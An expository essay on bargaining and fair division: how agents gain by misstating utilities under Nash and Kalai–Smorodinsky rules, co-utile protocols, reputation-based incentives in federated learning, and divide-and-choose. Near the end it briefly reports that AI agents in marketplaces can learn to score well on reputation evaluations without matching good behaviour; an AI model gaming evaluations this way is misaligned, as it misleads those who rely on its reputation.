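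In the same study, another 344 students played the same four-player games with fewer restrictions. Anyone could make, change or withdraw an offer or demand at any time, for at least five minutes unless they finished earlier. In one of the games, full cooperation rose from 48 to 86 per cent with demands. With offers, it rose from 63 to 77 per cent, or to 93 per cent when players could also chat. The improvement was not significant in every game. The first complete proposals were generally no more successful than under the strict protocols, so the gain seems to have come from the freedom to revise them. Proposals closer to an equal division were more likely to succeed, even though the players' contributions were unequal.

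## What happens when agents misstate their preferences?

In the protocols in the previous section, Ann and Bob bid, propose or choose. It would be simpler for an arbitrator to ask both for their utility functions and calculate the fair division. But the arbitrator cannot check their answers, and each person's answer affects their own share.

A distortion game models misreporting. Each agent reports a utility function, which may be false. The arbitrator applies a bargaining solution to the reports as if they were true, and each agent judges the outcome by its true utility.

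### Hiding a dislike of risk

Suppose first that only the curvature of Ann's and Bob's utility is private. Everybody knows that both want as much of the good as possible and that both get nothing if they disagree. If Bob admits that his utility is a square root, the Nash solution gives him a third of the good. If he claims that it is linear, like Ann's, the problem looks symmetric and he gets half, which raises his true utility from 1.15 to 1.41.

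| Ann's share under the Nash solution | Bob reports a square root | Bob reports linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports linear utility | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ann reports a square root | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each agent does better by reporting a linear utility function, whatever the other reports, so linear reporting is a dominant strategy. The theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler suggests a similar incentive. If an agent gains when its opponent is more risk-averse, each agent has reason to appear less risk-averse.

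Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that under the Nash solution, an agent does best to report the least concave utility function that fits its known ranking of the outcomes. When the agents are dividing one good, that function is linear. At the Nash division, moving a small amount of the good from Bob to Ann raises her reported utility by the same proportion as it lowers his. If Ann reports linear utility and has a share of x, her proportional gain per unit is 1/x. No concave utility function that starts at 0 gives her a larger gain, because its slope at x is at most its average slope up to x. A linear report therefore moves the division as far in her favour as any risk-averse report can.

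Claiming linear utility is also the best lie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution. If all reports run from 0 to 1, a concave report is on or above the straight line. A report above the line makes Ann look more satisfied with any given share, so the rule gives her less. Bob gets 38 per cent if he reports honestly and half if he claims linear utility.

An agent who reports linear utility gets at least half of the good, whatever the other agent reports. This is because the Nash solution gives each agent at least half of its largest reported utility, and half of the largest linear utility corresponds to half of the good. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, traces the bound on utility to Joel Sobel. On a graph of reported utilities, the line that touches the frontier at the Nash point meets each axis at twice that agent's Nash utility. The feasible set lies on or below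 this line, so neither agent's largest utility can be more than twice what it gets.

Every Nash equilibrium therefore splits the good equally, and neither agent needs to know anything about the other. As a fraction of the largest gain each could get, Ann receives 0.50 and Bob 0.71. Honest reports would have given the worse-off agent 0.58 under the Nash solution and 0.62 under the KS solution, so lying lowers the equity guarantee a little.

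The egalitarian solution has no such floor, because it depends on the unit in which agents report. If Bob divides his reported utility by a thousand, he gets nearly all of the good. Ann can do the same, and neither has a best report, because an agent can always get more of the good by reporting smaller numbers. Under the utilitarian solution, they would compete to report the largest numbers instead.

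Agents can sometimes gain by appearing more risk-averse than they are. Roth and Rothblum's result gives them a reason to do so when an agreement could leave someone worse off than disagreement. In a model of bargaining with incomplete information, Osborne also found that an agent may have this incentive.

### Claiming to love risk

These results assume that agents can report only concave utility functions. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, calls such reports credible declarations and interprets the restriction to mean that the agents' risk aversion is common knowledge. Gómez doubts that an agent willing to lie would report only risk-averse preferences, at least when no arbitrator enforces the restriction.

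Gómez therefore lets agents report any increasing utility function. If the reported utilities of the possible divisions do not form a convex set, a coin toss decides who gets everything. An efficient division can then arise in equilibrium if and only if both agents like it at least as much as the coin toss. Ann must get at least half of the good and Bob at least a quarter, so Ann's share can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

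Suppose Bob honestly reports √(1 − x), while Ann claims that her utility is 1 − √(1 − x), as if three quarters of the good were worth only half as much to her as the whole. The two reported utilities add up to 1 in every division, so the Nash solution gives each agent a reported utility of one half, and Ann gets three quarters of the good. Bob cannot do better by changing his report. If his report makes the set convex, Ann still gets at least half of her reported maximum, which requires giving her at least three quarters of the good. If it doesn't, he faces the coin toss, which he likes no better than getting a quarter of the good.

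Some equilibria are wasteful. If Ann reports x³ and Bob reports (1 − x)², the arbitrator tosses the coin. Ann then expects 0.5 and Bob 1, although an equal split would give Bob 1.41. Ann could avoid the toss only by changing her report so that Bob gets at least half of his claimed maximum, which takes 71 per cent of the good. Bob could avoid it only by leaving Ann 79 per cent. Both prefer the toss to giving up that much.

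The coin toss keeps the equity guarantee at 0.50, but the shares no longer have to be equal, and the order of the reports now matters. If Ann can commit to a report before Bob makes his, she can secure three quarters. Gómez regards the wider range as an improvement, because equal division always favours the more risk-averse agent, who has more risk aversion to hide. But that is a bias only if the honest Nash division is the fair one. Bob's lie corrects a flaw in the rule if his fear of ending up with nothing is a poor reason to give him less.

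According to Serrano, the equilibrium outcomes of a 2006 version of Gómez's game make up the whole efficient frontier, and adding uncertainty brings the outcome close to the Nash solution. Nash's remedy for the demand game works similarly.

### Bread and wine

With several goods, agents can also lie about which goods they prefer. Suppose Ann and Bob divide one unit of bread and one unit of wine. Ann's utility from b units of bread and w units of wine is b^0.8 × w^0.2, and Bob's is the square root of b^0.4 × w^0.6. Ann mostly wants bread, while Bob prefers wine and again dislikes risk. If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives Ann 80 per cent of the bread and 40 per cent of the wine.

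If everybody knows how Ann and Bob rank bundles, Bob can hide only his dislike of risk. His least concave report drops the square root from his utility function, while Ann's true utility is already her least concave report. When Bob makes this report, Ann's share falls to two thirds of the bread and a quarter of the wine.

If their rankings are private too, neither agent has a dominant strategy. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, linked this distortion game to a market with equal incomes. Both agents start with half of each good and trade at prices that balance supply and demand, and neither can buy more than the total supply of a good. Sobel proved that any allocation this market produces with the agents' true preferences is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. The theorem covers a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash and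 KS.

In the example, Ann would spend 80 per cent of her income on bread and Bob 40 per cent. The market balances when a unit of bread costs 0.6 and a unit of wine 0.4, which gives each of them an income of 0.5. Ann spends 0.4 on bread and 0.1 on wine, which buys her two thirds of the bread and a quarter of the wine. They happen to reach the same allocation when their rankings are public.

To reach the market allocation in the distortion game, both agents report the utility 0.6b + 0.4w. The rule then gives each a reported utility of 0.5. Many allocations give these utilities, so the agents also suggest how to break the tie, and both name the market allocation. Bob's reported weights serve as prices. Since he gets at least half of his reported maximum whatever Ann reports, her bundle can cost at most 0.5 at those prices. She already has the best bundle she can afford, so she can't gain by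 changing her report. The same is true of Bob.

Kıbrıs extends the result to any number of agents who bring their own goods, and to every rule that is efficient and individually rational for the reported utilities. All market allocations are again equilibrium outcomes, and every equilibrium in which all agents report linear utilities gives a market allocation. With three or more agents, the second result requires that everyone prefer a bundle with some of each good to a bundle that lacks one. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) shows that equal-income market allocations are also equilibrium outcomes for many agents under a rule that adds up utilities after putting them on a common scale.

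In these linear equilibria, the choice of bargaining solution makes almost no difference. If everyone reports the same price list, no trade can raise one agent's reported utility without lowering another's. An efficient and individually rational rule must then give each agent a bundle worth exactly what they brought, even if the rule would otherwise favour one of them.

### Equilibria that waste gains

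The distortion game also has equilibria in which agents do not report linear utilities, and these can be inefficient. Suppose Ann and Bob both claim that bread is almost useless without an equal amount of wine, and vice versa. The rule then gives each of them half of both goods. To get more bread, Ann would have to compensate Bob according to his report, which would take far more wine than the bread is worth to her. Bob faces the same obstacle, so neither gains by changing reports, even though both would prefer the market allocation.

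| Reports | Ann's bread and wine | Bob's bread and wine | Ann's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Linear | 0.67 and 0.25 | 0.33 and 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| "Only in equal amounts" | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last row also shows the worst equilibrium outcome. Either agent can secure a bundle at least as good as half of each good, whatever the other reports, by claiming to want the goods almost only in equal amounts. The equity guarantee is therefore 0.50, as with one good.

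With public goods, lies can prevent a project that everyone wants. Suppose two neighbours could light their street at a cost of 1 per lamp. Each lamp is worth 0.7 to each of them, but both report 0.2. A rule that is individually rational for the reports can charge a neighbour who reports 0.2 at most that much per lamp. The other would then have to pay at least 0.8, which is more than a lamp is worth to them. Neither gains by changing only their own report, so the street stays dark, although each lamp would be worth 1.4 to the two of them together. Kıbrıs gives a general example of this kind, and also shows that equilibria in linear reports are efficient if everyone prefers having some private consumption and some of the public good to lacking either.

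### One liar and an honest partner

Stuart Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Suppose Ann is honest and Bob knows her utility function. Bob can then work out which outcomes the rule would choose for the different utility functions he might report, and get the one he likes best by reporting the matching function. Armstrong states that, under the Nash and KS solutions, these outcomes include every one that is better for both than disagreement.

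The proof is correct, but the outcome depends on which reports Ann or the arbitrator will believe. Bob can get 90 per cent of the good by claiming that, compared with no deal, any smaller share would be ten times as bad for him as 90 per cent would be good. Even a small chance of a smaller share then looks unacceptable to him, and the Nash solution gives him the 90 per cent. In the distortion games above, nobody would believe this claim, because everyone knows that Bob prefers any share to nothing. If he can report only risk-averse utilities that start at 0, the admissible outcomes give him at most half of the good, so he picks half.

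Ann could make the same kind of claim if she were willing to lie. If both insist that anything less than 90 per cent is worse than no deal, they will not reach an agreement. Their reports now function as demands, as in Nash's demand game, and any division can again be an equilibrium.

| Who may lie | Claims that others believe | Ann's share of the single good | Worse-off agent's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
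| Both | Risk-averse utility | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both | Any increasing utility, with no deal worth 0 | 0.5 to 0.75, or a coin toss | 0.50 |
| Only Bob | Risk-averse utility | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Only Bob | "A smaller share is worse than no deal" | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Both | "A smaller share is worse than no deal" | anything | 0 |

Agents' knowledge of each other matters more when there are several goods. If Ann reports honestly and Bob knows her preferences, his best linear report puts weights of 0.68 on bread and 0.32 on wine. This overstates how much he likes bread and raises the price Ann pays for it. He ends up with 41 per cent of the bread and 69 per cent of the wine, which he slightly prefers to the market allocation. Ann's gain falls from 0.55 to 0.52, which is still more than she would get from half of each good. If Bob misjudged her tastes, he could choose the wrong weights and end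 up worse off than if he had reported honestly.

Armstrong therefore suggests hiding one's utility or trading with many partners, since a lie that exploits them all is harder to construct. Hiding one's utility doesn't help when there is only one good and agents report risk-averse utilities, because Bob's best lie does not depend on what he knows about Ann.

### Can a rule make honesty safe?

*In the Pareto world liars prosper*, an earlier post by Armstrong, proves that every efficient and symmetric rule sometimes rewards a liar. The proof uses two negotiations, with utilities written as pairs and Ann's listed first.

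- In one, the efficient options are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 0), so the rule picks the middle one. Bob lies that it is worth only 0.4 to him.
- In the other, the rule picks (0.55, 0.55). Ann exaggerates her utility from two other options, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and reports them as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.95, 0.4).

With a few inferior options added to the first negotiation, either lie produces the same reported problem, whose efficient frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0). Whichever point on this frontier the rule picks, one of them gains by lying. If the point is before the corner at (0.95, 0.4), Bob gains because his true payoff is more than 0.95. If it is at the corner or beyond, Ann gains because her true payoff is at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

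A designer who gives up symmetry to make honesty a dominant strategy gains little when agents divide a single good. Mizukami and Wakayama (2020), in *Dominant strategy implementation of bargaining solutions*, study this setting under welfarism, the assumption in Nash's framework that the solution depends only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point. They show that, under some mild further conditions, the only rules a protocol can implement in dominant strategies are dictatorial, meaning that one agent gets everything whatever anyone reports.

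The earlier version, *Implementability and the Axioms of Bargaining Theory* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2007), explains how the dictator arises. Ann always wants more of the good, so if her report could change her share, she would give whichever report got her the most. Honest reporting is always in her interest only if her share does not depend on her report, and the same goes for Bob. If nothing goes to waste, any change in one share changes the other, so neither report can affect the division and the split must be fixed.

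An equal split is one of them, but it violates welfarism. Compare two pairs of agents, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and x as Ann's share. In the first pair, Ann's utility is x and Bob's is √(1 − x). In the second, Ann's is 2x − x² and Bob's is 1 − x. Both pairs can reach the same combinations of utilities, so welfarism requires the same utilities for both. An equal split instead gives the first pair 0.50 and 0.71, and the second pair 0.75 and 0.50. Giving Ann everything produces 1 and 0 in both cases, and only such dictatorial splits satisfy welfarism.

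Under the theorem, a designer can still avoid appointing a dictator by dropping welfarism. A protocol that splits the good equally without collecting reports gives agents no opportunity to lie, and it reaches the same division as the distortion game with risk-averse reports. Tossing a coin to decide who chooses the outcome also makes honesty safe, but it loses the gain that risk-averse agents get from a sure division. The 2007 paper excludes such a lottery by requiring a rule that selects one outcome to also select every other outcome that gives each agent the same utility as the first.

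With three or more agents, a protocol can remove the incentive to lie without being a dictatorship. In an example from the 2007 paper, one agent reports which of two lotteries it prefers, and that report determines which of the other two agents gets the whole good. The first agent gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to lie. The paper presents the example as a technical exception, and it is no fairer than dictatorship.

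### Equal resources, unequal utility

If two agents have equal claims on the goods and can make only credible reports, equality of resources still holds when they misstate their preferences. With one good, each agent gets half. With several, each can secure at least the utility it would get from half of every good. In the linear equilibria, their bundles also have equal market value, so each could have afforded the other's bundle and neither would want to swap.

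If agents report their preferences honestly, the KS solution equalises their utilities, measured as percentages of their largest possible gains. This equality is lost when they misreport. In the linear equilibrium with bread and wine, Ann gets 55 per cent of her largest possible gain and Bob gets 74 per cent. An agent who admits to being easily satisfied gets less, so nobody has a reason to admit it.

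The bundles are equal in value only because Ann and Bob start with equal claims. If Ann already owned 80 per cent of both goods and Bob 20 per cent, under Kıbrıs's theorem the result would be a market with those endowments. Bob would get 11 per cent of the bread and 43 per cent of the wine, together worth a fifth of the total, the same share he started with.

A designer who wants to equalise utility therefore needs evidence that the agents cannot easily fake. Armstrong suggests looking at their history, their reactions or, if they have any, their code. The arbitrator could then judge how much Bob fears a gamble without relying on his word.

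## What does a co-utile protocol guarantee?

An arbitrator who asks Ann and Bob for their utility functions gives both a reason to lie. A group of computer scientists in Tarragona has tried to avoid this problem with protocols that don't require agents to report their preferences. Roughly speaking, they call a protocol co-utile if each agent does best for itself by helping the other. The group designs protocols mainly for computer networks in which no central operator can punish cheats, and presents co-utility as a source of fairness as well as cooperation.

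Co-utility extends an earlier idea about privacy to any kind of utility. Domingo-Ferrer (2011), in *Coprivacy*, called a protocol coprivate if a player's best way to protect her own privacy is to help another player protect his. One example is Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through volunteers' computers. Each new user makes the others harder to pick out, so people who join to protect their own privacy also protect everyone else's.

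### Protocols with and without reports

In their 2015 paper, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call a protocol self-enforcing if it always leads to an equilibrium in which every agent gets more than 0, the assumed value of staying out. If it uses reports about preferences to choose the equilibrium, they call it a coordination protocol.

They use the battle of the sexes to illustrate the trouble with reports. A wife wants to go to the opera and her husband wants to go to a football match, but both would rather go out together than separately. The game looks like this in simple numbers, with the wife's payoff first.

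| | Husband goes to the opera | Husband goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
| Wife goes to the opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Wife goes to the football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Under the protocol, the husband and wife each report where they would go if the other went to the opera, and where if the other went to the football. The protocol uses these reports to find the equilibria. If there are several, it picks the one the wife ranks highest.

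If both are honest, they go to the opera. But the husband can claim that he would go to the football whatever his wife did. Going to the football together is then the only equilibrium, and he gets 2 instead of 1. This is a small distortion game, and he can lose by lying if he misjudges his wife. If she would rather see the opera alone than go to the football with him, the protocol sends them to separate events and he gets 0, whereas if he had been honest they would have gone to the opera together.

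Payments can remove the incentive to lie. In William Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If Ann values a painting at 10 and Bob values it at 6, Ann pays 6 whether she bids 10 or 7, so understating her value doesn't help her. She gains 4 and Bob gains nothing. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues still count the auction as self-enforcing, because every bidder has a chance of winning and so expects to gain on average.

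Co-utile protocols are supposed to work without payments or reports of agents' preferences. This is difficult because a protocol must then suit the agents without any information about what they prefer.

### Strict and relaxed co-utility

The 2015 paper defines two versions of co-utility for games between two agents. A self-enforcing protocol without reports is strictly co-utile if it gives each agent the highest utility that agent could get from any combination of strategies. It is relaxedly co-utile if at least one agent gets its highest utility.

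Strict co-utility is impossible when Ann and Bob divide their unit of the good, because each needs the whole unit to reach the maximum. When strict co-utility is possible, there is no conflict to settle, but there may still be several equilibria. Suppose two friends get 2 each if they meet at a café, 1 each if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. A protocol that sends both to the café is strictly co-utile. But if each expects the other at the station, going there is also an equilibrium. The protocol's recommendation of the café is easy to trust, since neither friend could want the other to ignore it.

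Relaxed co-utility allows much more unequal outcomes. The internet's congestion rule, under which senders slow down when the line fills up, is a good test. These are the bandwidths from the 2015 paper for two senders, Ann and Bob, with Ann's first.

| | Bob obeys | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ann obeys | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann cheats | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

The rule is not self-enforcing, but the other three cells are equilibria, including the unequal ones. Under the rule "Ann always sends at full speed and Bob slows down", neither can gain by deviating, both get more than 0, and Ann gets 3, the most anyone can get. This unequal rule is relaxedly co-utile, while the rule that gives both senders 2 is not co-utile.

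The group's later papers use a different definition. According to Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, a protocol is co-utile if it meets three conditions:

1. It is self-enforcing.
2. Every agent gets strictly more by taking part than by staying out.
3. No other protocol would make some agent better off and nobody worse off.

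Agents no longer have to reach a maximum, but the outcome must be Pareto-efficient. The lopsided congestion rule also meets this requirement if a sender who stays out gets no bandwidth, because any change would leave Ann with less than 3.

### "A fair level of utility"

The 2015 paper concludes that under relaxed co-utility everyone achieves "at least a fair level of utility". Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make a stronger claim in the project description for their funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, where they say that a player's best way to maximise her own utility is to ensure the others get "a fair share of utility".

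The definitions do not support these claims. They require only that the other agent get more than 0, or more than it would get by staying out. Suppose a protocol for the demand game has Ann ask for 99 per cent of the good and Bob for 1 per cent. Like every efficient split in that game, this is an equilibrium, so the protocol is self-enforcing. Both do better than without an agreement, and no other division would help one without hurting the other. All three later conditions hold, although Bob gets only 10 per cent of his largest gain. A protocol could give one of them a millionth of the good and still be co-utile.

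Relaxed co-utility can rule out an equal split. If Ann and Bob may each demand any share from 0.01 to 0.99, only the two most unequal divisions, where one of them gets 0.99, are relaxedly co-utile.

Elsewhere, the 2015 paper describes its aim more modestly. It says that mechanism design looks for a socially desirable outcome, while a self-enforcing protocol only has to give each agent enough to make taking part worthwhile. This description matches what the definitions require.

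They could reply that nobody should use co-utility to divide a good between Ann and Bob. They say helping others is the best strategy only in a controlled environment or for a particular class of utilities. Co-op News, reviewing the group's 2018 book, adds that each agent in the model keeps its own payoff, so the agents have no common pot to divide.

This is a good reply when the helper loses nothing by helping. But Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also apply co-utility to ridesharing, where both sides gain from a shared trip and still disagree about the fare. Suppose a detour costs the driver 2 euros and the passenger would otherwise pay 20 euros for a taxi. Any fare between 2 and 20 euros makes both better off, but at 19 euros the driver gets 17 of the 18 euros they gain together. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' 2018 theory chapter also cites a study on partnership buyouts, where the partners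 disagree about price too.

### Anonymous queries

In the 2015 paper's main application, interests often align. Suppose Ann and Bob use a search engine that records who sends each query. Ann can send a query herself or ask Bob to send it and pass on the answer, though Bob can refuse.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues measure a person's privacy by how evenly the recorded queries are spread. They use Claude Shannon's entropy,

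H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each query in the record. The more even the record, the higher H is and the less the search engine can tell about the person's main interests.

Suppose Ann's record contains three queries about diabetes and one about football, and Bob's contains one about diabetes and three about football. Both records then have an H of 0.81. Ann now wants to look up diabetes again.

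| What happens | Ann's privacy | Bob's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends the query herself | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Bob sends it for her | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Bob refuses, and Ann sends it herself | 0.72, after a delay | 0.81 |

Bob helps Ann because her query makes his own record more even. Both reach their best outcome, and the protocol is strictly co-utile, unless Ann cares much about the delay in getting an answer from Bob.

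Ann doesn't know Bob's record, and the authors assume that she puts the chance that he will help at one half. Asking him then raises her privacy by 0.045 on average, so she asks him if the possible delay matters less to her than that gain. The paper's utility formula has a term for delay, but it seems to contain a mistake. If Ann values a quick answer and still has time left, the formula gives her more utility when Bob refuses than when he answers. In the table, delay lowers her utility.

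If Bob's record looked like Ann's, sending her query would lower his privacy from 0.81 to 0.72, so he would refuse. Refusing would be his best option, and the protocol would still count as relaxedly co-utile, but Ann would have lost time and gained nothing. The 2015 proof doesn't rule this out because it shows only that everyone's H is positive, and Ann's H would be positive without the protocol too. The later definition is better here because it compares taking part with staying out.

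The protocol therefore works best among people with different interests. If everyone mostly searches for the same thing, nobody has a reason to send anyone else's main query. Entropy is also a crude measure of privacy. Bob's privacy has improved as measured by H, but he now looks more interested in diabetes than he is, which could hurt him if an insurer saw his record.

Ann also reveals her query to whoever sends it. In the 2011 version, she spreads repeated requests over many peers so that none of them learns much about her. The 2015 version assumes that peers communicate through anonymous channels.

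### Reputation as an incentive

Where agents' interests don't align, Domingo-Ferrer, Farràs and colleagues try to align them with reputation. In *Self-enforcing protocols via co-utile reputation management* (2016), they acknowledge that no design can make a protocol self-enforcing for every type of agent behaviour. They add a reputation system based on EigenTrust, which combines the opinions of peers who have dealt with an agent and gives more weight to peers with good reputations. Their system is itself co-utile, so selfish agents have a reason to maintain it, and it can be used to make other protocols co-utile.

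Suppose a sender who cheats in the congestion game loses reputation worth 1.5 units of bandwidth. Cheating against an obedient sender now yields 1.5, compared with 2 for obeying, and cheating against another cheat yields −0.5, down from 1. Each sender does best by obeying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives them 2 each. The equity guarantee rises from 1 to 2 units of bandwidth.

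Reputation can enforce an unfair rule just as effectively as a fair one. If the system punishes Bob but not Ann for cheating, Bob obeys and Ann sends at full speed. The only equilibrium then has a payoff of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob. The result depends on which behaviour the system counts as good, and the definition of co-utility doesn't specify that.

The most detailed application is the 2021 protocol for federated learning, in which many people's devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. A manager sends out the current model, each device (a "peer") calculates an update from its own data, and the manager combines these updates into a new model. Peers can sabotage the model with bad updates, and the manager can learn about a peer's private data from its update.

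Under the protocol, a peer never sends its own update to the manager. It encrypts the update so that only the manager can read it, signs the message and passes it to a second peer. The second peer tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to submit the update or pass it on again, and so does everyone who receives it later. The manager then judges the update without knowing where it came from:

- If the update is good, its author and the first peer to receive it each gain half a unit of reputation.
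- If it is bad, each peer along the route shows a signed message from the one before, until the trail reaches the author, who loses a whole unit.

The protocol rewards only the first recipient because, if everyone along the route shared the reward, each peer would rather submit an update than pass it on and split the reward. The manager would then know that every submitter had received the update directly from its author. Since recipients can't tell whether they are the first, the chance of a reward gives all of them a reason to help. The author can't withhold the first recipient's reward, because it needs a receipt from that peer to claim its own.

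Reputation is useful to a peer because, if it has little, the manager may discard its updates and well-regarded peers refuse to pass on its messages. New peers start with zero reputation, so a cheat gains nothing by returning under a new name.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 peers over 500 rounds of training. Ninety peers always produced good updates, while ten produced bad ones 80 per cent of the time. Reputations tracked this behaviour with a correlation of 0.998. Once the system had settled, about 80 per cent of the updates that the manager discarded on the basis of reputation were bad. One bad peer that reformed after round 100 needed roughly 260 rounds to catch up with the good ones. But the researchers fixed how often each peer produced good updates, so the simulation doesn't test whether selfish peers would choose to behave well. They address that question with arguments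 about each participant's incentives.

Those arguments assume that the manager can recognise a bad update. In the experiments, the manager looked for updates unusually far from the average. By the paper's own account, such methods work poorly when peers have very different data, which is when honest peers are most likely to look suspicious. A rejected update lowers a peer's reputation by twice as much as an accepted one raises it. An honest peer whose updates the manager rejects more than a third of the time will therefore lose reputation, unless it gains enough by passing on other peers' updates. A peer with unusual data could follow every rule and still have little influence on the model.

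Some of the incentives also go beyond ordinary self-interest. *Circuit-Free General-Purpose Multi-Party Computation via Co-Utile Unlinkable Outsourcing* (Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón, 2021) uses reputation to let people compute a result together, such as a vote count, without revealing who supplied which input. Randomly assigned peers keep track of everyone's reputation, and their stated motive is "to preserve fairness in the community", which a purely selfish agent would not share.

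Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón also say they can't guarantee truthful inputs. Being honest benefits a participant in some calculations but not in others. If two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer, one who exaggerates and is found to be the richer still doesn't know whether that's true. In other cases, a liar may be the only one to learn the correct result. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón suggest converting reputation into payments from time to time if reputation alone is too weak an incentive.

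### Related protocols from 2025 and 2026

*The Smart Contract Model* (2025) pursues similar aims without using the term co-utility. It analyses a protocol through which two parties swap assets. If both comply, each gets a utility of 1, and neither can gain by deviating alone. A party that complies never ends up with less than 0, even if the other cheats. These properties are close to the conditions for co-utility, but the equal payoffs are an assumption of the model, so they do not show that the parties agreed on a fair price before the swap.

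*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) studies three agents who repeatedly exchange items and take turns acting as go-between for the other two. It defines a protocol as safe if no alliance can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. This condition protects agents from being cheated but does not specify how much each should gain.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supporting cooperation, including reputation, on AI agents built from six language models. The agents played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each is tempted not to. Without any support, they defected throughout. The two most effective methods were contracts that attach payments to particular actions and a mediator that plays on behalf of agents who delegate to it. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the agents' partners kept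 changing, as is normal in a large network.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem for all four methods. If some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, the players can achieve those payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium once the method is in place. Like co-utility, the theorem requires an improvement for everyone but not an equal one. Raising one player's payoff from 4 to 20 and the other's from 4 to 4.01 would be enough.

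Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *AgentReputation* that existing reputation systems fail in online marketplaces for AI agents because agents can learn to do well on the evaluation itself. An agent that is good at one kind of task may also be bad at another, and some checks on its work are much more thorough than others. A reputation system that misjudges behaviour will reward the wrong agents, however strong its incentives are.

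Some designers treat fairness as a separate requirement. In *CYCle*, Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025) want participants in shared machine learning to gain as much accuracy as possible, and they also want the gains distributed fairly. None of the three conditions for co-utility requires a fair distribution.

### Adding a floor

Co-utility draws on several older ideas about protocols. The 2015 paper cites Thomas Schelling for the battle of the sexes, a game in which the agents must settle on one of several equilibria. It uses Vickrey's auction as its example of rules that reward honesty, and takes a diagram of mechanism design from Leonid Hurwicz and Stanley Reiter. The 2018 chapter also cites Maskin's work on implementation. Apart from textbooks, neither reference list includes the bargaining work of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, or Rubinstein.

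That work could supply the missing standard of fairness. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that the minimum of 0 in their definition is a convention. A designer who wants every agent to get more can shift the utilities so that a higher minimum becomes the new zero. To choose that minimum, the designer needs a disagreement point, a common scale for gains and some idea of what is feasible. If we again measure each agent's gain as a fraction of the agent's largest possible gain, Ann and Bob have these options.

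| Minimum gain for each agent | Shares of the good that Ann can get |
|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | more than 0 and less than 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.70 | none |

A minimum of 0.618 leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

To guarantee a minimum, a protocol's rules must eliminate every equilibrium below it. Recommending a division that meets the minimum is not enough. If Ann and Bob play the demand game, they can ignore the recommendation, and a split of 99 to 1 is still an equilibrium. Moulin's bidding procedure guarantees a minimum of 0.618, and the multimatum guarantees 0.50. Neither requires anyone to report a utility function, and both lead Ann and Bob to an efficient division that is better for each than no agreement.

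However, both procedures need someone to enforce their rules, while co-utile protocols are meant for networks without a central authority.

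## Do procedures for dividing goods stay fair under strategic play?

Two children can share a cake with little supervision if one cuts it and the other picks a piece. Heirs and business partners use similar rules. The literature on fair division judges such procedures by standards that need no common scale of utility, because each agent assesses the outcome only by its own values:

- Proportionality: each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the total value.
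- Envy-freeness: no agent would rather have another agent's bundle than its own.
- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1): an agent may envy another, but the envy would vanish if we removed a single good from the other's bundle.

EF1 is meant for goods that nobody can split. If Ann and Bob both want the same painting, one of them will envy the other under any procedure. The standards are easiest to apply when a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, as in the examples below. Two agents are then free of envy exactly when each values its own bundle at half the total or more. With three agents, one can have more than a third of the total, by its own valuation, and still envy another who has more.

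### Divide-and-choose

Suppose Ann cuts the good into two pieces and Bob chooses one. Bob can secure half the value by taking the piece he prefers, and Ann can secure half by cutting two pieces that she likes equally. Neither needs to know anything about the other to do this. When they divide their usual unit of the good, Bob takes the larger piece, so Ann does best to cut it in half. The multimatum, which resembles this procedure, leads to the same equal split.

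The cutter can do better when tastes differ. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Ann likes both flavours equally, and Bob wants only chocolate. The whole cake is worth 1 to each of them. If Ann knows Bob's tastes, she cuts off a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob takes it, because the other piece has less chocolate. Ann keeps all the vanilla and almost half the chocolate.

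| Division | Ann's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cuts, knowing Bob's tastes | about 0.75 | about 0.50 |
| Bob cuts, knowing Ann's tastes | about 0.50 | about 1.00 |
| Bob gets two thirds of the chocolate, Ann the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If Bob cuts, he separates the flavours and adds a crumb of chocolate to the vanilla piece so that Ann will take it. Whoever cuts keeps the surplus, and the chooser gets about half. Tossing a coin to decide who cuts would give Ann an average of 0.625 and Bob an average of 0.75.

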